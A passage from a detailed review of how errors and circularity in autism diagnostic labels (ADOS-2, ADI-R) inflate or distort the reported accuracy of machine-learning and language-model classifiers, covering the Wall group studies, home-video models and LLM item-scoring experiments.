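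*An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* (Yu, Wyman and colleagues, 2025) compared Module 3 classifications with expert diagnoses in research studies in Philadelphia. Sensitivity was 89.4% and specificity was 81.7%. Reviews agree on sensitivity but not on specificity. *Autism diagnosis in children and adolescents* (Fulceri, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 69%. An older review by Lebersfeld and colleagues, as summarised by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, put specificity at 81% to 85%. The difference probably depends on which non-autistic children the studies included.

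Adults with other psychiatric conditions show how large that effect can be. *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Schizophrenia Are Better Differentiated by Positive Symptoms Than Negative Symptoms* reports that 17 of 39 people with schizophrenia met the ADOS-2 criteria, although none of them was autistic. None of the typically developing volunteers met the criteria. Schizophrenia can flatten a person's expression and reduce conversation, and the ADOS-2 gives points for both.

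Kılıncel, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations*, describe similar findings. In a Japanese study by Nakamura and colleagues, the ADOS-2 wrongly classified 52.5% of people with schizophrenia as autistic. Maddox and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 30% among adults with complex psychiatric conditions. Among children on a psychiatric ward, assessed by Colombi and colleagues, the ADOS-2 did little better than a coin toss. (The pooled averages in the review by Kılıncel and colleagues are less reliable than these individual results. They supposedly cover 3,021 people, but the data listed for them add up to 535.)

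### Sex and ethnicity

Researchers test an item for bias by comparing people from different groups who have the same overall level of autistic traits. If girls score lower on the item than boys with the same overall level, the item works differently for girls.

*Analysis of Race and Sex Bias* applied this test to 6,269 children at one clinic. Of 140 comparisons, 16 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The clearest result was that girls scored about half a standard deviation lower than comparable boys on hand mannerisms, such as finger flicking. Examiners may overlook these movements in girls, or girls may make fewer of them. In either case, a classifier trained to reproduce the scores would learn the difference.

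The evidence on ethnicity is less consistent. In the same study, examiners tended to score Black children slightly lower than White children with similar overall traits. Yu, Wyman and colleagues mostly found the opposite for Black and Asian children on three Module 3 items: language level, offering information, and compulsions or rituals. None of the three counts towards the classification, and the combined effect was less than a quarter of a point on a 48-point scale. Their sample included only 87 Black and 21 Asian children, too few to detect most differences.

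Bias in single items therefore seems to have little effect on ADOS-2 totals, though it could matter more to a classifier trained on one item. But these tests estimate the overall level from the same ADOS-2 scores, so they would miss the bias if examiners underrated girls equally on every item. Williams (2022), in *Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)*, notes that the behaviours used to define autism came from samples of mostly White boys, so a bias shared by all the items is plausible.

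### What label errors do to reported accuracy

Suppose a study has 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic people, by best-estimate diagnosis, and takes its labels from an instrument with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which are close to the values Yu, Wyman and colleagues report.

| Clinical diagnosis | Labelled autistic | Labelled not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 90 | 10 |
| Not autistic | 20 | 80 |

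The labels are wrong for 30 of the 200 people. A classifier that always matched the clinical diagnosis would score only 85% against these labels. One that always matched the instrument would score 100%, so anyone comparing published accuracy would choose it, even though it would get the diagnosis wrong for those 30 people.

Suppose a classifier scores 90% against the same labels, and so disagrees with 20 of them. If all 20 labels are wrong, the classifier is right about 190 people, or 95%. If all 20 are correct, it is right about only 150, or 75%. The reported accuracy alone can't show which case is true. In either case, the classifier has reproduced at least ten of the instrument's 30 mistakes, because it disagrees with only 20 labels.

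When the groups are the same size, a classifier that always matches the diagnosis can score at most the average of the instrument's sensitivity and specificity. The next table gives this ceiling for several of the samples above.

| People assessed | Source | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in research studies, Module 3 | Yu, Wyman and colleagues | 89.4% | 81.7% | 86% |
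| Children and adolescents, pooled | Fulceri and colleagues | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| Adults with autism or schizophrenia | Nakamura, cited by Kılıncel and colleagues | 74% | 47.5% | 61% |
| Children on a psychiatric ward, Module 3 | Colombi, cited by Kılıncel and colleagues | 58.3% | 56.5% | 57% |

In the last two groups, ADOS-2 labels would make a perfect diagnostic classifier look nearly useless.

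### Random and systematic errors in training

A label error is random, for this purpose, if nothing in the recording predicts it. An examiner who ticks the wrong box makes a random error. Random errors make learning slower, because some autistic people end up in the non-autistic group and vice versa, so the groups look more alike. In the example, 90 of the 110 people labelled autistic are autistic, and so are 10 of the 90 labelled not autistic. A feature that differs by D between the true groups therefore differs between the labelled groups by

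(90/110 − 10/90) × D = 0.71D

The number of participants needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so a difference 0.71 times as large requires about twice as many participants (1/0.71² ≈ 2). With random label errors at this rate, a study of 40 participants would therefore detect a difference about as well as a study of 20 with correct labels.

With enough participants, though, a classifier can learn the right pattern from labels with random errors. If someone with certain features has a probability p of being autistic, the probability that the label says "autistic" is

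0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

The probability of an "autistic" label rises steadily with p, so the classifier still ranks people in the right order. Only the threshold shifts, because the label is more likely than not to be "autistic" once p passes 0.43. The classifier will therefore call slightly too many people autistic, which researchers can correct if they know the error rates.

Systematic labeling errors correlate with something the classifier can detect. Suppose the 20 non-autistic people mislabeled as autistic all have schizophrenia and a flat facial expression. A classifier that measures expression will learn to label such people autistic, and cross-validation will count those predictions as correct. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 would only reinforce the error. In a clinic where 40 of every 100 non-autistic patients had a flat expression, the classifier's specificity would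 be 60%.

Random errors in the labels lower the reported accuracy, while systematic errors can raise it even as they make the classifier worse. Real labels contain both kinds. An examiner's slips are random, but if the same examiner scores every session in a study and is strict about gestures, the classifier learns that strictness too.

Errors that come from the session itself are systematic too, because the label and the features describe the same hour. A child who slept badly may avoid the examiner's eyes, get a high score and also have unusual gaze features, so the classifier will appear to have got that child right. It will also appear right about a child who conceals signs of autism, shows few on the recording and gets a low score. Researchers could detect both mistakes by comparing the classifier's answer with a diagnosis that draws on other evidence, but not by comparing it with the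 ADOS-2 score.

### The case for ADOS-2 labels

ADOS-2 scores have an advantage over diagnoses as training labels because the examiner scores what happened in the session, and most of that is on the recording. A diagnosis may depend on information that isn't in the video, such as a parent's memory of the child's second birthday. With only a few dozen participants, a classifier trained to predict a label that depends on missing information is likely to learn shortcuts instead.

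ADOS-2 labels also mean much the same thing in different places, because the activities and scoring rules are standard. According to the University of California, San Francisco, examiners must reach at least 80% agreement with an independent trainer before they collect research data, so that laboratories around the world score items the same way. Best-estimate diagnosis has no comparable standard and depends on the team and the evidence available. But clinicians who use the ADOS-2 only in their practice don't have to meet the 80% standard, so researchers who take labels from clinic records should find out who scored them.

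Fulceri and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on eight autism instruments and editions. It was moderate for the ADOS-2 and low or very low for the others. A researcher who needs a single instrument has good reason to choose the ADOS-2.

For item scoring, the examiner's score is simply the right target. Lin and colleagues wanted a program to propose the scores an examiner would give, so it doesn't matter that a score of 2 for unusual eye contact is not a diagnosis. The main problem left is disagreement between examiners, which also gives a fair standard of comparison. If two examiners agree on 78% of recordings, a program that agrees with one of them on 78% is doing about as well as a second examiner. (Building a classifier from the item scores and then testing it against the ADOS-2 result is a different matter, because the answer is already in the input.)

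The items can be too coarse even for scoring behaviour. Lemler and colleagues started with an existing coding scheme, similar to an ADOS-2 item, that gave one rating for mannerisms per six-minute segment. That rating didn't show a neural network when a child was flapping. They wrote new definitions and marked the start and end of every movement, which took far more work but gave the network specific movements to learn.

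### Several examiners

Adding examiners is the cheapest improvement, because they can score existing recordings. If one examiner's total has a reliability of 0.53 to 0.70, the average of two has a reliability of 0.69 to 0.82. For a yes-or-no label, if three examiners are each wrong 15% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 6% of the time. The real gain will be smaller, because examiners tend to make the same mistakes about people who are hard to classify. More examiners also can't correct for a child behaving unusually on the day of the recording or recover the developmental history.

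Researchers can have more than one specialist diagnose each child. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*, one specialist assessed each child in person. A second, who didn't know the first one's conclusion, made a diagnosis from the medical history, examination findings and a video of part of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third specialist decided. This guards against one doctor's habits, but all the specialists relied on much of the same evidence, so an unhelpful interview could mislead all of them.

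### Several instruments

A second instrument can supply what the ADOS-2 leaves out. The usual choice is the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R), a long interview with a parent about the child's development. Fulceri and colleagues give it a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 84%. If its errors were independent of those of the ADOS-2, the two could be combined in these ways:

| Rule for the label "autistic" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
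|---|---|---|
| ADOS-2 alone | 90% | 69% |
| Both instruments positive | 54% | 95% |
| Either instrument positive | 96% | 58% |

Requiring both instruments to indicate autism would label almost half of the autistic children "not autistic", while accepting either would mislabel more of the non-autistic children. *Diagnostische Beobachtungsskala für Autistische Störungen (ADOS)*, an early evaluation of the German version, reports 79% agreement between the two instruments, but a kappa of only 0.23.

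Keeping only the children on whom both instruments agree would make the labels cleaner, but it would worsen the spectrum effect by leaving out those who are hardest to diagnose. When the instruments disagree, a clinician who weighs both results along with everything else known about the child can judge the case better than a fixed rule can.

### Clinicians' certainty

The doctors in the study of 349 children also rated how certain they were, from 1 to 10, before they saw the ADOS-2 result. The published figures can be split roughly at a certainty of 7. The diagnosis later changed for about seven of some 250 children above the split (3%) and about 28 of some 100 below it (27%). Asking the doctors this one extra question therefore identified most of the diagnoses that later changed.

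Researchers could use ratings of diagnostic certainty to give doubtful diagnoses less weight in training. They could also report accuracy separately for certain and uncertain diagnoses, because a classifier that does well only on the certain ones adds little to what clinicians already know. Leaving uncertain cases out of the test would inflate accuracy, just as keeping only children on whom two instruments agree does.

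A confident diagnosis can still be wrong. In the same study, doctors who observed a child for longer changed their diagnosis less often, but they were no more certain beforehand. Certainty also seems to depend on particular behaviours. *Clinical correlates of diagnostic certainty in children and youths with Autistic Disorder*, a study of 1,511 young people, reports that some ADOS items were more strongly associated with certainty than others. A classifier trained mainly on confident diagnoses may therefore learn what clinicians regard as typical autism, and do worse with people whose autism looks different.

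### Follow-up diagnosis

A second diagnosis a few years later draws on evidence that no single session contains, such as whether the difficulties lasted and how the child got on at school. This matters most for toddlers, since clinicians are somewhat uncertain about close to a third of early autism diagnoses. A language delay that resembled autism at age two may have resolved by five, while difficulties with friendship may have become obvious.

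Follow-up is slow and expensive, and families who drop out may differ from those who stay. Children also change, so a different diagnosis at age six doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, and a classifier can't reasonably be expected to find in a video of a toddler something that developed later. The second clinician should make a diagnosis before seeing the first one or the classifier's output. Otherwise, the follow-up will partly repeat the original label.

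## Classifiers built from the assessment's own items

Researchers trained some autism classifiers on item scores from the same assessment that had produced the labels. These studies are circular because each classifier partly repeats a label that its inputs helped to produce. This matters for video because a long-running line of home-video research began with attempts to shorten the ADOS and the ADI-R (a long interview with a parent).

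### Why copying an assessment is easy

The argument against circular studies has five steps:

1. An examiner gets the ADOS-2 classification by adding up item scores and comparing the total with a cut-off.
2. Anyone who has those scores can get the same classification by addition, without machine learning.
3. Someone who has only some of the scores can still come close, because they are part of the total and because people who score high on one item tend to score high on others.
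4. All this would be true even if the total had nothing to do with autism.
5. A classifier that predicts the classification accurately from item scores has therefore not been shown to recognise autism.

Suppose an examiner ignores the children and fills in 14 items for each by drawing 0, 1 or 2 at random. A researcher labels the half with the higher totals "autistic" and gives a classifier only seven of the items. It will match the label about

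1/2 + arcsin(√(7/14))/π = 75%

of the time, although the score sheets say nothing about any child. If the researcher leaves out the half of the children whose totals are nearest the middle, the match rises to about 88%. With only the highest and lowest tenths, it is about 95%. Real item scores also correlate with one another. If the average correlation between items were 0.4, the classifier would match about 90% of labels without leaving anyone out.

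A circular study can still be useful. Other research has compared the ADOS with clinical diagnoses, so a short form that always gave the same result as the full version would be just as accurate. But the two have to agree for children near the cut-off too, and a circular study can't show that the short form is better than the full version.

A classifier is only partly circular when its inputs are software measurements of a video and its label is the examiner's rating of the same session, as in the gaze study by Yu and colleagues. The examiner didn't calculate the rating from those measurements, so the two can disagree. If they agree, the software has probably measured something the examiner saw, or something else that correlates with the rating. Agreement doesn't show that the examiner was right about the child, which matters if the aim is diagnosis but not if it is item scoring.

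| Input | Label | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Item scores | Classification from the same instrument | The label is a sum of the inputs, compared with a cut-off |
| Item scores | Diagnosis by clinicians who know the instrument's result | The input is part of the clinicians' evidence |
| Features from video of a session | Examiner's rating of that session | The same behaviour, measured separately |
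| Ratings of a home video | Diagnosis from a clinic | Only the child |

### Eight items and seven questions

Dennis Wall's research group, then at Harvard, published two studies in 2012 that each used an instrument's items to predict that instrument's result. *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (Wall, Dally and colleagues, 2012) compared 15 machine-learning methods on interview answers about 966 people. The best was a decision tree that needed only seven of the interview's 93 items. Those seven covered understanding of language, conversation, eye contact, three kinds of play and the age at which a difficulty first appeared. The other study did the same with the ADOS module for children with little speech and kept eight of its 29 items.

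| | ADOS, eight items | Interview, seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, autistic and not | 612 and 15 | 891 and 75 |
| Accuracy in cross-validation | 100% | 99.9% |
| Majority guess | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| Test data, autistic and not | 446 and 0 | 1,976 and 17 |
| Real non-autistic cases correct in the test | None available | 9 of 17 |
| Artificial non-autistic cases correct | 94.4% | 99.9% and 93.8% |

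The interview study was fully circular, because its training labels came from a research collection that had computed each child's status from the interview's own scores. The ADOS study was slightly less circular, because two of its eight items are about play, which the original ADOS algorithm does not count.

In the interview test, the classifier correctly identified all but one of the 1,976 autistic cases but 9 of the 17 non-autistic cases, a specificity of 53% (95% interval 31% to 74%). Its overall accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for labelling every case autistic.

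Wall and colleagues point out that all eight misclassified people were on the autism spectrum according to the ADOS, and that five had an earlier diagnosis on the spectrum. The classifier may therefore have been right about some of them and the interview wrong. If so, that is a reason not to treat the interview's classification as the true answer for everyone else.

### The attempt to repeat the results

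Bone, Goodwin and colleagues (2015), in *Applying machine learning to facilitate autism diagnostics*, repeated the analyses with a later download of the original collection and with a second collection that had many more non-autistic people. They trained the same kind of decision tree on either the short set of items or the full set. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Comparison | Collection | Short set | All items |
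|---|---|---|---|
| ADOS: autism against non-spectrum | Original (942 and 12) | 87% | 96% |
| ADOS: autism against non-spectrum | Second (858 and 102) | 94% | 99% |
| ADOS: autism and milder "autism spectrum" against non-spectrum | Second | 83% | 90% |
| Interview: autism against clearly non-autistic | Original (1,027 and 81) | 99% | 99% |
| Interview: autism against everyone else | Original (1,027 and 142) | 89% | 88% |
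| Interview: autism against everyone else | Second (462 and 218) | 80% | 87% |

The 87% in the first row depends on 12 non-spectrum children, and the short set classified nine of them correctly, so it doesn't clearly show a failure to reproduce the original 100%. On the two extreme groups from the original collection, the seven interview questions did almost as well as Wall and colleagues had reported.

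The larger collection provides better evidence. Both 2012 studies had left out people with intermediate results, which makes the task easier, as in the example with random scores. When Bone and colleagues put the milder ADOS category back, the balanced accuracy of the eight items fell from 94% to 83%. (About half of the autistic children in that comparison seem to have had the milder classification, compared with 8% in the whole collection, so the fall might be smaller in a typical clinic.)

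They also found little special about the eight items. The 21 items that Wall's group had discarded reached 95% in the second collection, compared with 94% for the chosen eight. When the decision tree could use all 29 items in the newer version of the original data, it used nine, only five of which were among the eight. One would expect this if almost any large subset of items can predict the total.

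Some objections would apply even if every figure had held up. An examiner who scores eight items instead of 29 saves a little paperwork after the session, but the session takes just as long. Examiners may base a score on behaviour from any of the activities, and research on the scores' reliability has always used all of them. Nobody had shown that an examiner could skip the activities that seemed unnecessary, or that the same items would give valid scores in a parent's living room.

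The interview is easier to shorten, since a clinician can ask some questions without the others. But Wall and colleagues took the seven answers from full interviews. A parent who has spent an hour recalling a child's early years may answer differently from one who is asked the same question without that preparation, and only a trial of the short interview could show whether that matters.

Bone and colleagues also criticised the artificial non-autistic cases in the ADOS study. Wall's group had made them by drawing each item score separately from the scores of real non-autistic children in the training data, so the cases were not independent of that data. They were probably also too easy to classify. Suppose 10 of 100 non-autistic children score high on all seven items and the other 90 score high on none. A rule that classifies a child as autistic when at least four scores are high will misclassify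 10% of these children. Among artificial children made by drawing each score separately, only about 0.3% will have four or more high scores, because high scores no longer tend to occur together in the same child.

Others accepted the criticism. For instance, *Study protocol of the ASD-Net, the German research consortium* repeats that the shortened ADOS doesn't save administration time and so seems to have no benefit.

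The critics thought shortening might still work. In *Use of machine learning to improve autism screening and diagnostic instruments*, Bone, Bishop and colleagues (2016) tried it with 1,264 autistic people and 462 people who had other developmental or psychiatric disorders. They cut the interview to five questions and kept 95% of its performance, according to a summary by ACAMH (2018), a British child mental health association. Their sample included many more non-autistic people than Wall's group had used, and these were people a clinic might need to tell apart from autistic patients.

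### Strangers scoring home videos

Wall's group, by then at Stanford, next tested whether people without clinical training could supply the item scores from home videos. Tariq, Daniels and colleagues (2018) collected 162 videos for *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, 116 of autistic children and 46 of typically developing ones. The videos averaged a little over two minutes. Three raters who did not know the diagnoses answered 30 multiple-choice questions about each child's behaviour. The team then ran the answers through eight existing models trained on ADOS or interview score sheets. Watching and scoring a video took a median of four minutes.

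Switching from score sheets to videos affected the models very differently. For each model, the table compares the lowest specificity that Tariq and colleagues report from earlier tests with its specificity on the videos.

| Model | Trained on | Earlier tests | Home videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 12 features | ADOS Module 3 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, 9 features | ADOS Module 2 | 89.4% | 31.4% |
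| Logistic regression, 10 features | ADOS Module 3 | 89% | 51.0% |
| Support vector machine, 10 features | ADOS Module 3 | 87% | 17.6% |
| Decision tree, 8 features | ADOS Module 1 | 83.3% | 22.4% |
| Decision tree, 7 features | Interview | 79.7% | 37.3% |
| Logistic regression, 5 features | ADOS Module 2 | 67% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine, 5 features | ADOS Module 2 | 58% | 54.9% |

The model with the best specificity on score sheets classified every child in the videos as autistic. Sensitivity was at least 94.5% for all eight models, so nearly all the errors were false positives. This is probably because a typical child may not point, share a toy or hold a conversation during two minutes of video, and a model trained on full sessions can treat a skill the video doesn't show as an impairment.

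The five-feature logistic regression did best, with an AUC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 86%. Tariq and colleagues chose it after comparing all eight classifiers on these videos, so they needed new videos to test it. Its performance held up fairly well on 66 videos of new children, half of them autistic, with an AUC of 0.89. It correctly classified 29 of the 33 autistic children (88%, interval 73% to 95%) and 24 of the 33 others (73%, interval 56% to 85%).

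With 26 of the 66 videos left out as inconclusive, specificity was no higher than 83%, not the reported 88.2%. The model had made nine false alarms, and only four were among the videos left out. That left five false alarms among at most 29 non-autistic children.

Age doesn't seem to explain the main result, although the autistic children in the original 162 videos were older, with an average age of 4 years 10 months compared with 2 years 11 months. Calling every child over four autistic would have given a balanced accuracy of about 66%. The model's balanced accuracy was between 83% and 94% within each of the three age bands up to six years, and the average age gap was only six months in the 66 new videos. The gap may even have made the task harder, because younger children talk less and play more simply, which can look like autism to a rater. Only one non-autistic child was over six, so the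 study can't show how well the model works for older children.

The choice of videos is a bigger concern. The diagnoses came from parents or from tags on YouTube. Two clinicians checked 30 of the videos, and their judgements matched the stated diagnosis every time. This supports the labels, but it also suggests that the videos were easy to classify. In Gabrielsen's study, experts with ten minutes of video failed to refer 39% of autistic toddlers. Parents who send a video to an autism study, or post one on YouTube with "autism" in the tags, may well choose one with obvious signs. The comparison children were typically developing, so the spectrum effect also applies.

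Tariq and colleagues then trained a new model directly on the raters' answers, which removes the dependence on score sheets. Its AUC was 0.93 on a held-out fifth of the data and 0.86 on a separate set of videos. The training data contained three sets of ratings for each video, and the paper doesn't report whether the split kept all three together. If it didn't, leakage could account for some of the difference between the two AUCs.

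### From a 45-minute observation to one-minute clips

The clearest evidence of how these models perform on data other than score sheets comes from a study at three American autism centres, *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism* (Abbas, Garberson and colleagues, 2018). The researchers all worked for or advised Cognoa, the company that later developed Canvas Dx. They trained one model on interview records, for use with a short questionnaire that parents fill in on a phone. They trained another on ADOS records, for use with two or three one-minute home videos that an analyst watches and scores.

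An ADOS examiner observes a child directly for up to 45 minutes, so an analyst with three minutes of video will miss many behaviours. To allow for this, Abbas and colleagues replaced each severity score in the training data with a 1 if the examiner had seen the behaviour and a 0 otherwise. They then added copies of the records with some of the 1s changed to 0, until a 0 on any item was about equally common among autistic and non-autistic children. The model could then learn from a behaviour's presence but not its absence. This addresses the likely cause of the false alarms in the study by Tariq and colleagues.

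The clinical test included 162 children aged 18 months to six years. (The study by Tariq and colleagues has the same number by coincidence.) The clinics diagnosed 121 of them with autism and 29 with another condition, and 12 were neurotypical. Every child had an ADOS, and a licensed professional made the diagnosis. The classifier's inputs came from home, so they did not include the scores behind the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC of successive versions of the questionnaire model, each adding a refinement to the one above.

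| Version | Cross-validation on interview records | Parents' answers in the clinical study |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for younger and older children | 0.953 | 0.62 |
| Answers coded by severity | 0.965 | 0.67 |
| Summary features added | 0.972 | 0.68 |
| Up to 25% of children left as inconclusive | 0.991 | 0.72 |

A model that had seemed close to perfect was only moderately better than chance, with an AUC of 0.68. With 121 autistic and 41 other children, the interval around that figure is about 0.59 to 0.77, so sampling error can't explain the fall. A simple shortage of difficult cases in training can't explain it either, because about three-quarters of the non-autistic people in the interview records had another condition, much the same share as in the clinics. Abbas and colleagues attribute the fall to the change of setting, since a trained interviewer can explain a question and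 probe a vague answer, whereas a parent with a phone has only simplified wording to go on. They also say that cross-validation on the old records could not have detected the problem.

Adding the video model raised the AUC by 0.09, to about 0.77, with a 90% interval for the gain of 0.02 to 0.15. The short videos therefore seem to have added information that the parents' answers did not provide. But Abbas and colleagues had no other children with both kinds of data, so they fitted the combined model on the same 162 children they tested it on. The resulting bias is probably small, because the regression had only three parameters and they found no sign of overfitting. They also used these children to choose the range of inconclusive scores, which leaves more room for bias.

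The combined model was not clearly better than M-CHAT, a standard checklist for toddlers. Among the younger children its AUC was 0.08 higher, with a 90% interval from 0.03 lower to 0.19 higher. (Abbas and colleagues (2017) had posted an earlier version of the paper, which describes the same clinical study and doesn't count as a second one.)

### The reply: tests against clinical diagnoses

Wall's group and its collaborators have responded to critics mainly by citing later tests on new data, some of which used clinical diagnoses as the reference standard. Such tests are the right way to answer the charge of circularity, but some provide much stronger evidence than others.

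Duda, Kosmicki and Wall (2014) ran the eight-item ADOS classifier on 2,616 score sheets in *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism*. Most of the analysis again compared the classifier with the ADOS result, but 807 children also had clinical diagnoses. The classifier agreed with 96.8% of those diagnoses. Calling every child autistic would have agreed with 97.8%, because only 18 of the 807 were not autistic. The classifier got 15 of those 18 right, which gives a confidence interval for specificity of 61% to 94%. Seventeen of the 18 had another condition, most often a language delay, so they were at least a relevant comparison group. This test is less circular than the original study, but it is still not independent of the ADOS, because the inputs were ADOS scores and the clinicians had probably used the ADOS in making their diagnoses.

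Tariq and colleagues also cite the results of Bone and colleagues as independent support, describing 80% for the seven interview questions and 94% for the eight ADOS items as high performance. Both figures are correct, but the 94% excludes children in the milder category, and including them lowers it to 83%. Bone and colleagues also retrained the models on the new data and used the instruments' own classifications as labels. Their results therefore show how well a set of items can reproduce an instrument's classifications, but they don't show how a finished classifier compares with a clinical diagnosis.

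The strongest evidence for the reply is a study of 222 children reported by Tariq and colleagues. The seven-question classifier was run before the clinical evaluation. It correctly classified 89.9% of the 69 autistic children and 79.7% of the 153 others, with an interval for specificity of about 73% to 85%. The clinicians presumably asked the same parents about some of the same behaviours, so the evidence overlapped. But the diagnosis was not calculated from the seven answers, and the study had enough non-autistic children to give a useful estimate of specificity.

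In a clinical study, Abbas and colleagues compared their own questionnaire with a 2012 algorithm that apparently used the same seven questions. The published difference implies an AUC of only about 0.61 for the older algorithm. The two samples may have differed in how hard the children were to diagnose, and the parents may have received the questions in a different form. Until someone explains the gap between this figure and the earlier one, neither is a safe guide to how the questions would perform in another clinic.

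The reply therefore holds against the strongest version of the objection, that these classifiers can only copy their own instruments. The seven questions predicted diagnoses that clinicians had not yet made, and the five-feature model worked on videos outside its training data. But the reply doesn't support the 99% and 100% accuracies from 2012. Against clinical diagnoses, in samples with more than a handful of non-autistic children, balanced accuracy was at most 85%, and the AUC was sometimes below 0.7. The claim about time has also changed. A four-minute video rating is much quicker than an ADOS session, but it is a different assessment, and the old score sheets can't provide the evidence it needs.

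Both sides now seem to agree that classifiers should predict clinical diagnoses. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (Sollis, Wall and Washington, 2025) used diagnoses as the outcome and again looked for a few informative questions, this time in a toddler screening questionnaire.

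## Whether pretrained models make up for few participants

A pretrained model is a large neural network already trained on huge collections of text, images or video. Many of these models can describe what a child in a video is doing without further training. A network trained from scratch on a few dozen children has to learn from them what a face is and what pointing looks like, as well as how autistic children differ from others. A pretrained model should have to learn only that difference, so it might need far fewer labelled children.

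### Training and testing

If that is right, researchers need fewer participants to train a classifier, but not necessarily fewer to test it. The confidence interval for its accuracy depends only on how many people they tested and how many the classifier got right, whether or not it was pretrained.

Pretraining frees some participants for testing. If a model needs no further training, a team with 60 children can test it on all 60. An accuracy of 80% would then have a 95% interval from 68% to 88%, which is still wide. The interval is valid only if the team hasn't used those children to choose the model, the threshold or the prompt (the written instructions given to the model).

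If a test set includes YouTube clips, researchers usually can't check whether the pretrained model's developers used the same clips, with their titles, in pretraining.

Language models can reduce the number of expert labels that a test needs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method that treats a model's judgements as imperfect labels, estimates their error rates on a small expert-labelled set and then applies them to a large unlabelled one. This saves experts' time, but researchers still have to recruit and film every child in the large set. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels such a design needs and states that expert ratings remain the standard in mental health evaluation.

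### Do scored examples help?

Lin and colleagues tested the first part of the argument, that a few labelled children are enough to teach a pretrained model the clinicians' scale. They used eight of the 48 children in their study to check the output format and kept the other 40 for the test. They registered their hypotheses, the split and the success criteria before the model scored anyone, so they couldn't pick the most favourable analysis afterwards. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on their own servers and scored the eight speech-based items, such as conversation and rapport, as 0, 1 or 2.

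Their measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is

1 − (average squared difference between the model's and the clinician's scores) / (average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 0.30 therefore means that the squared disagreements were 30% smaller than chance would give.

In one method for scoring a new child, the model saw evidence from three other children and their clinicians' scores, which were 0, 1 and 2. In another, it judged only whether the new child showed fewer, similar or more difficulties than each of those three, and a fixed rule turned its answers into a score. Lin and colleagues then repeated both methods with deliberately wrong scores, changing every 0 to 1, every 1 to 2 and every 2 to 0.

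| Method | Mean kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, no examples | 0.30 | 45% |
| Extracted evidence, no examples | 0.22 | 37% |
| Three examples, correct scores | 0.25 | 38% |
| Three examples, wrong scores | 0.23 | 40% |
| Comparison with three children, correct scores | 0.22 | 45% |
| Comparison with three children, wrong scores | 0.15 | 43% |
| Most common score among the other children | −0.14 | 42% |

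Changing the examples' scores altered 107 of the model's 318 predictions, although some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Of the altered predictions, 45 became correct and 38 became incorrect, so the examples affected the predictions without bringing them closer to the clinicians' scores. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a kappa of 0.26 whether the examples' scores were correct or wrong.

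With 40 children, the study could have missed a modest benefit from correct scores. A rough calculation from its published bound suggests that they might raise kappa by as much as 0.1. Without the test with wrong scores, though, anyone who saw the predictions change with the examples could have concluded that the model was learning the clinicians' scale.

Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a related instrument, the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change. They had 163 recordings of 38 children, seven of whom were autistic. Giving the best model four labelled examples raised its balanced accuracy on verbal exchange from 33.6% to 37.9% (chance was 14.3%), but lowered it on stereotyped speech from 25.9% to 25.2% (chance was 16.7%). They seem to have calculated their published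 intervals as if the 326 half-recordings were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Marking who was speaking helped more consistently, in 12 of 14 comparisons. Lin and colleagues used transcripts without speaker labels, which may partly explain their modest results. They also had only one set of clinician scores, so nobody can say how far the model fell short of a second clinician.

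### Comparing moments and comparing children

Before the transcript study, Lin and colleagues ran pilot experiments on the video. Their system selected the four segments of each session that looked most atypical. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then rated these and four random segments without labels to distinguish them. It rated the selected segments 0.64 points higher on a ten-point scale. The two automatic methods therefore agreed to some extent about which moments within a child's session stood out, but no clinician checked the segments.

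Video did not help predict differences between children. Every video method predicted children's ADOS-2 totals less accurately than using the average total for everyone. The average was off by 4.73 points per child, compared with about 4.84 for the vision-language ratings and 4.96 to 5.63 for the other video methods. Three simple statistics from the transcript did better than the average, with an error of 4.04, but adding visual features weakened or removed that advantage.

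However, the learned video features predicted which recording a segment came from with 79% to 85% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing among about 50 recordings. The features evidently contained a lot of information about the particular child and room, which doesn't help to classify a new child.

These pilots were a hard test for any video model. The camera was high in a corner of the room, the children mostly faced away from it, and software found a face in only 1% of sampled frames. Pretraining can't recover eye contact that the camera didn't record, though a better-placed camera might give better results.

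### The rise to 0.46

After seeing the main results, Lin and colleagues looked for where scoring went wrong. The model gave far too many middle scores. For social response, 37 of the 40 children got a 1, but the probabilities behind those scores contained more information. For example, if the model gives one child probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another child 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, both get a 1, but their expected scores are 0.8 and 1.2.

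Expected scores ranked the children better than the final scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 instead of 0.36. Batch calibration, a standard correction that adjusts each child's probabilities using the model's output for the whole group, raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.46. Using the clinicians' scores for the other 47 children to set cut-offs on the expected score raised kappa to 0.50.

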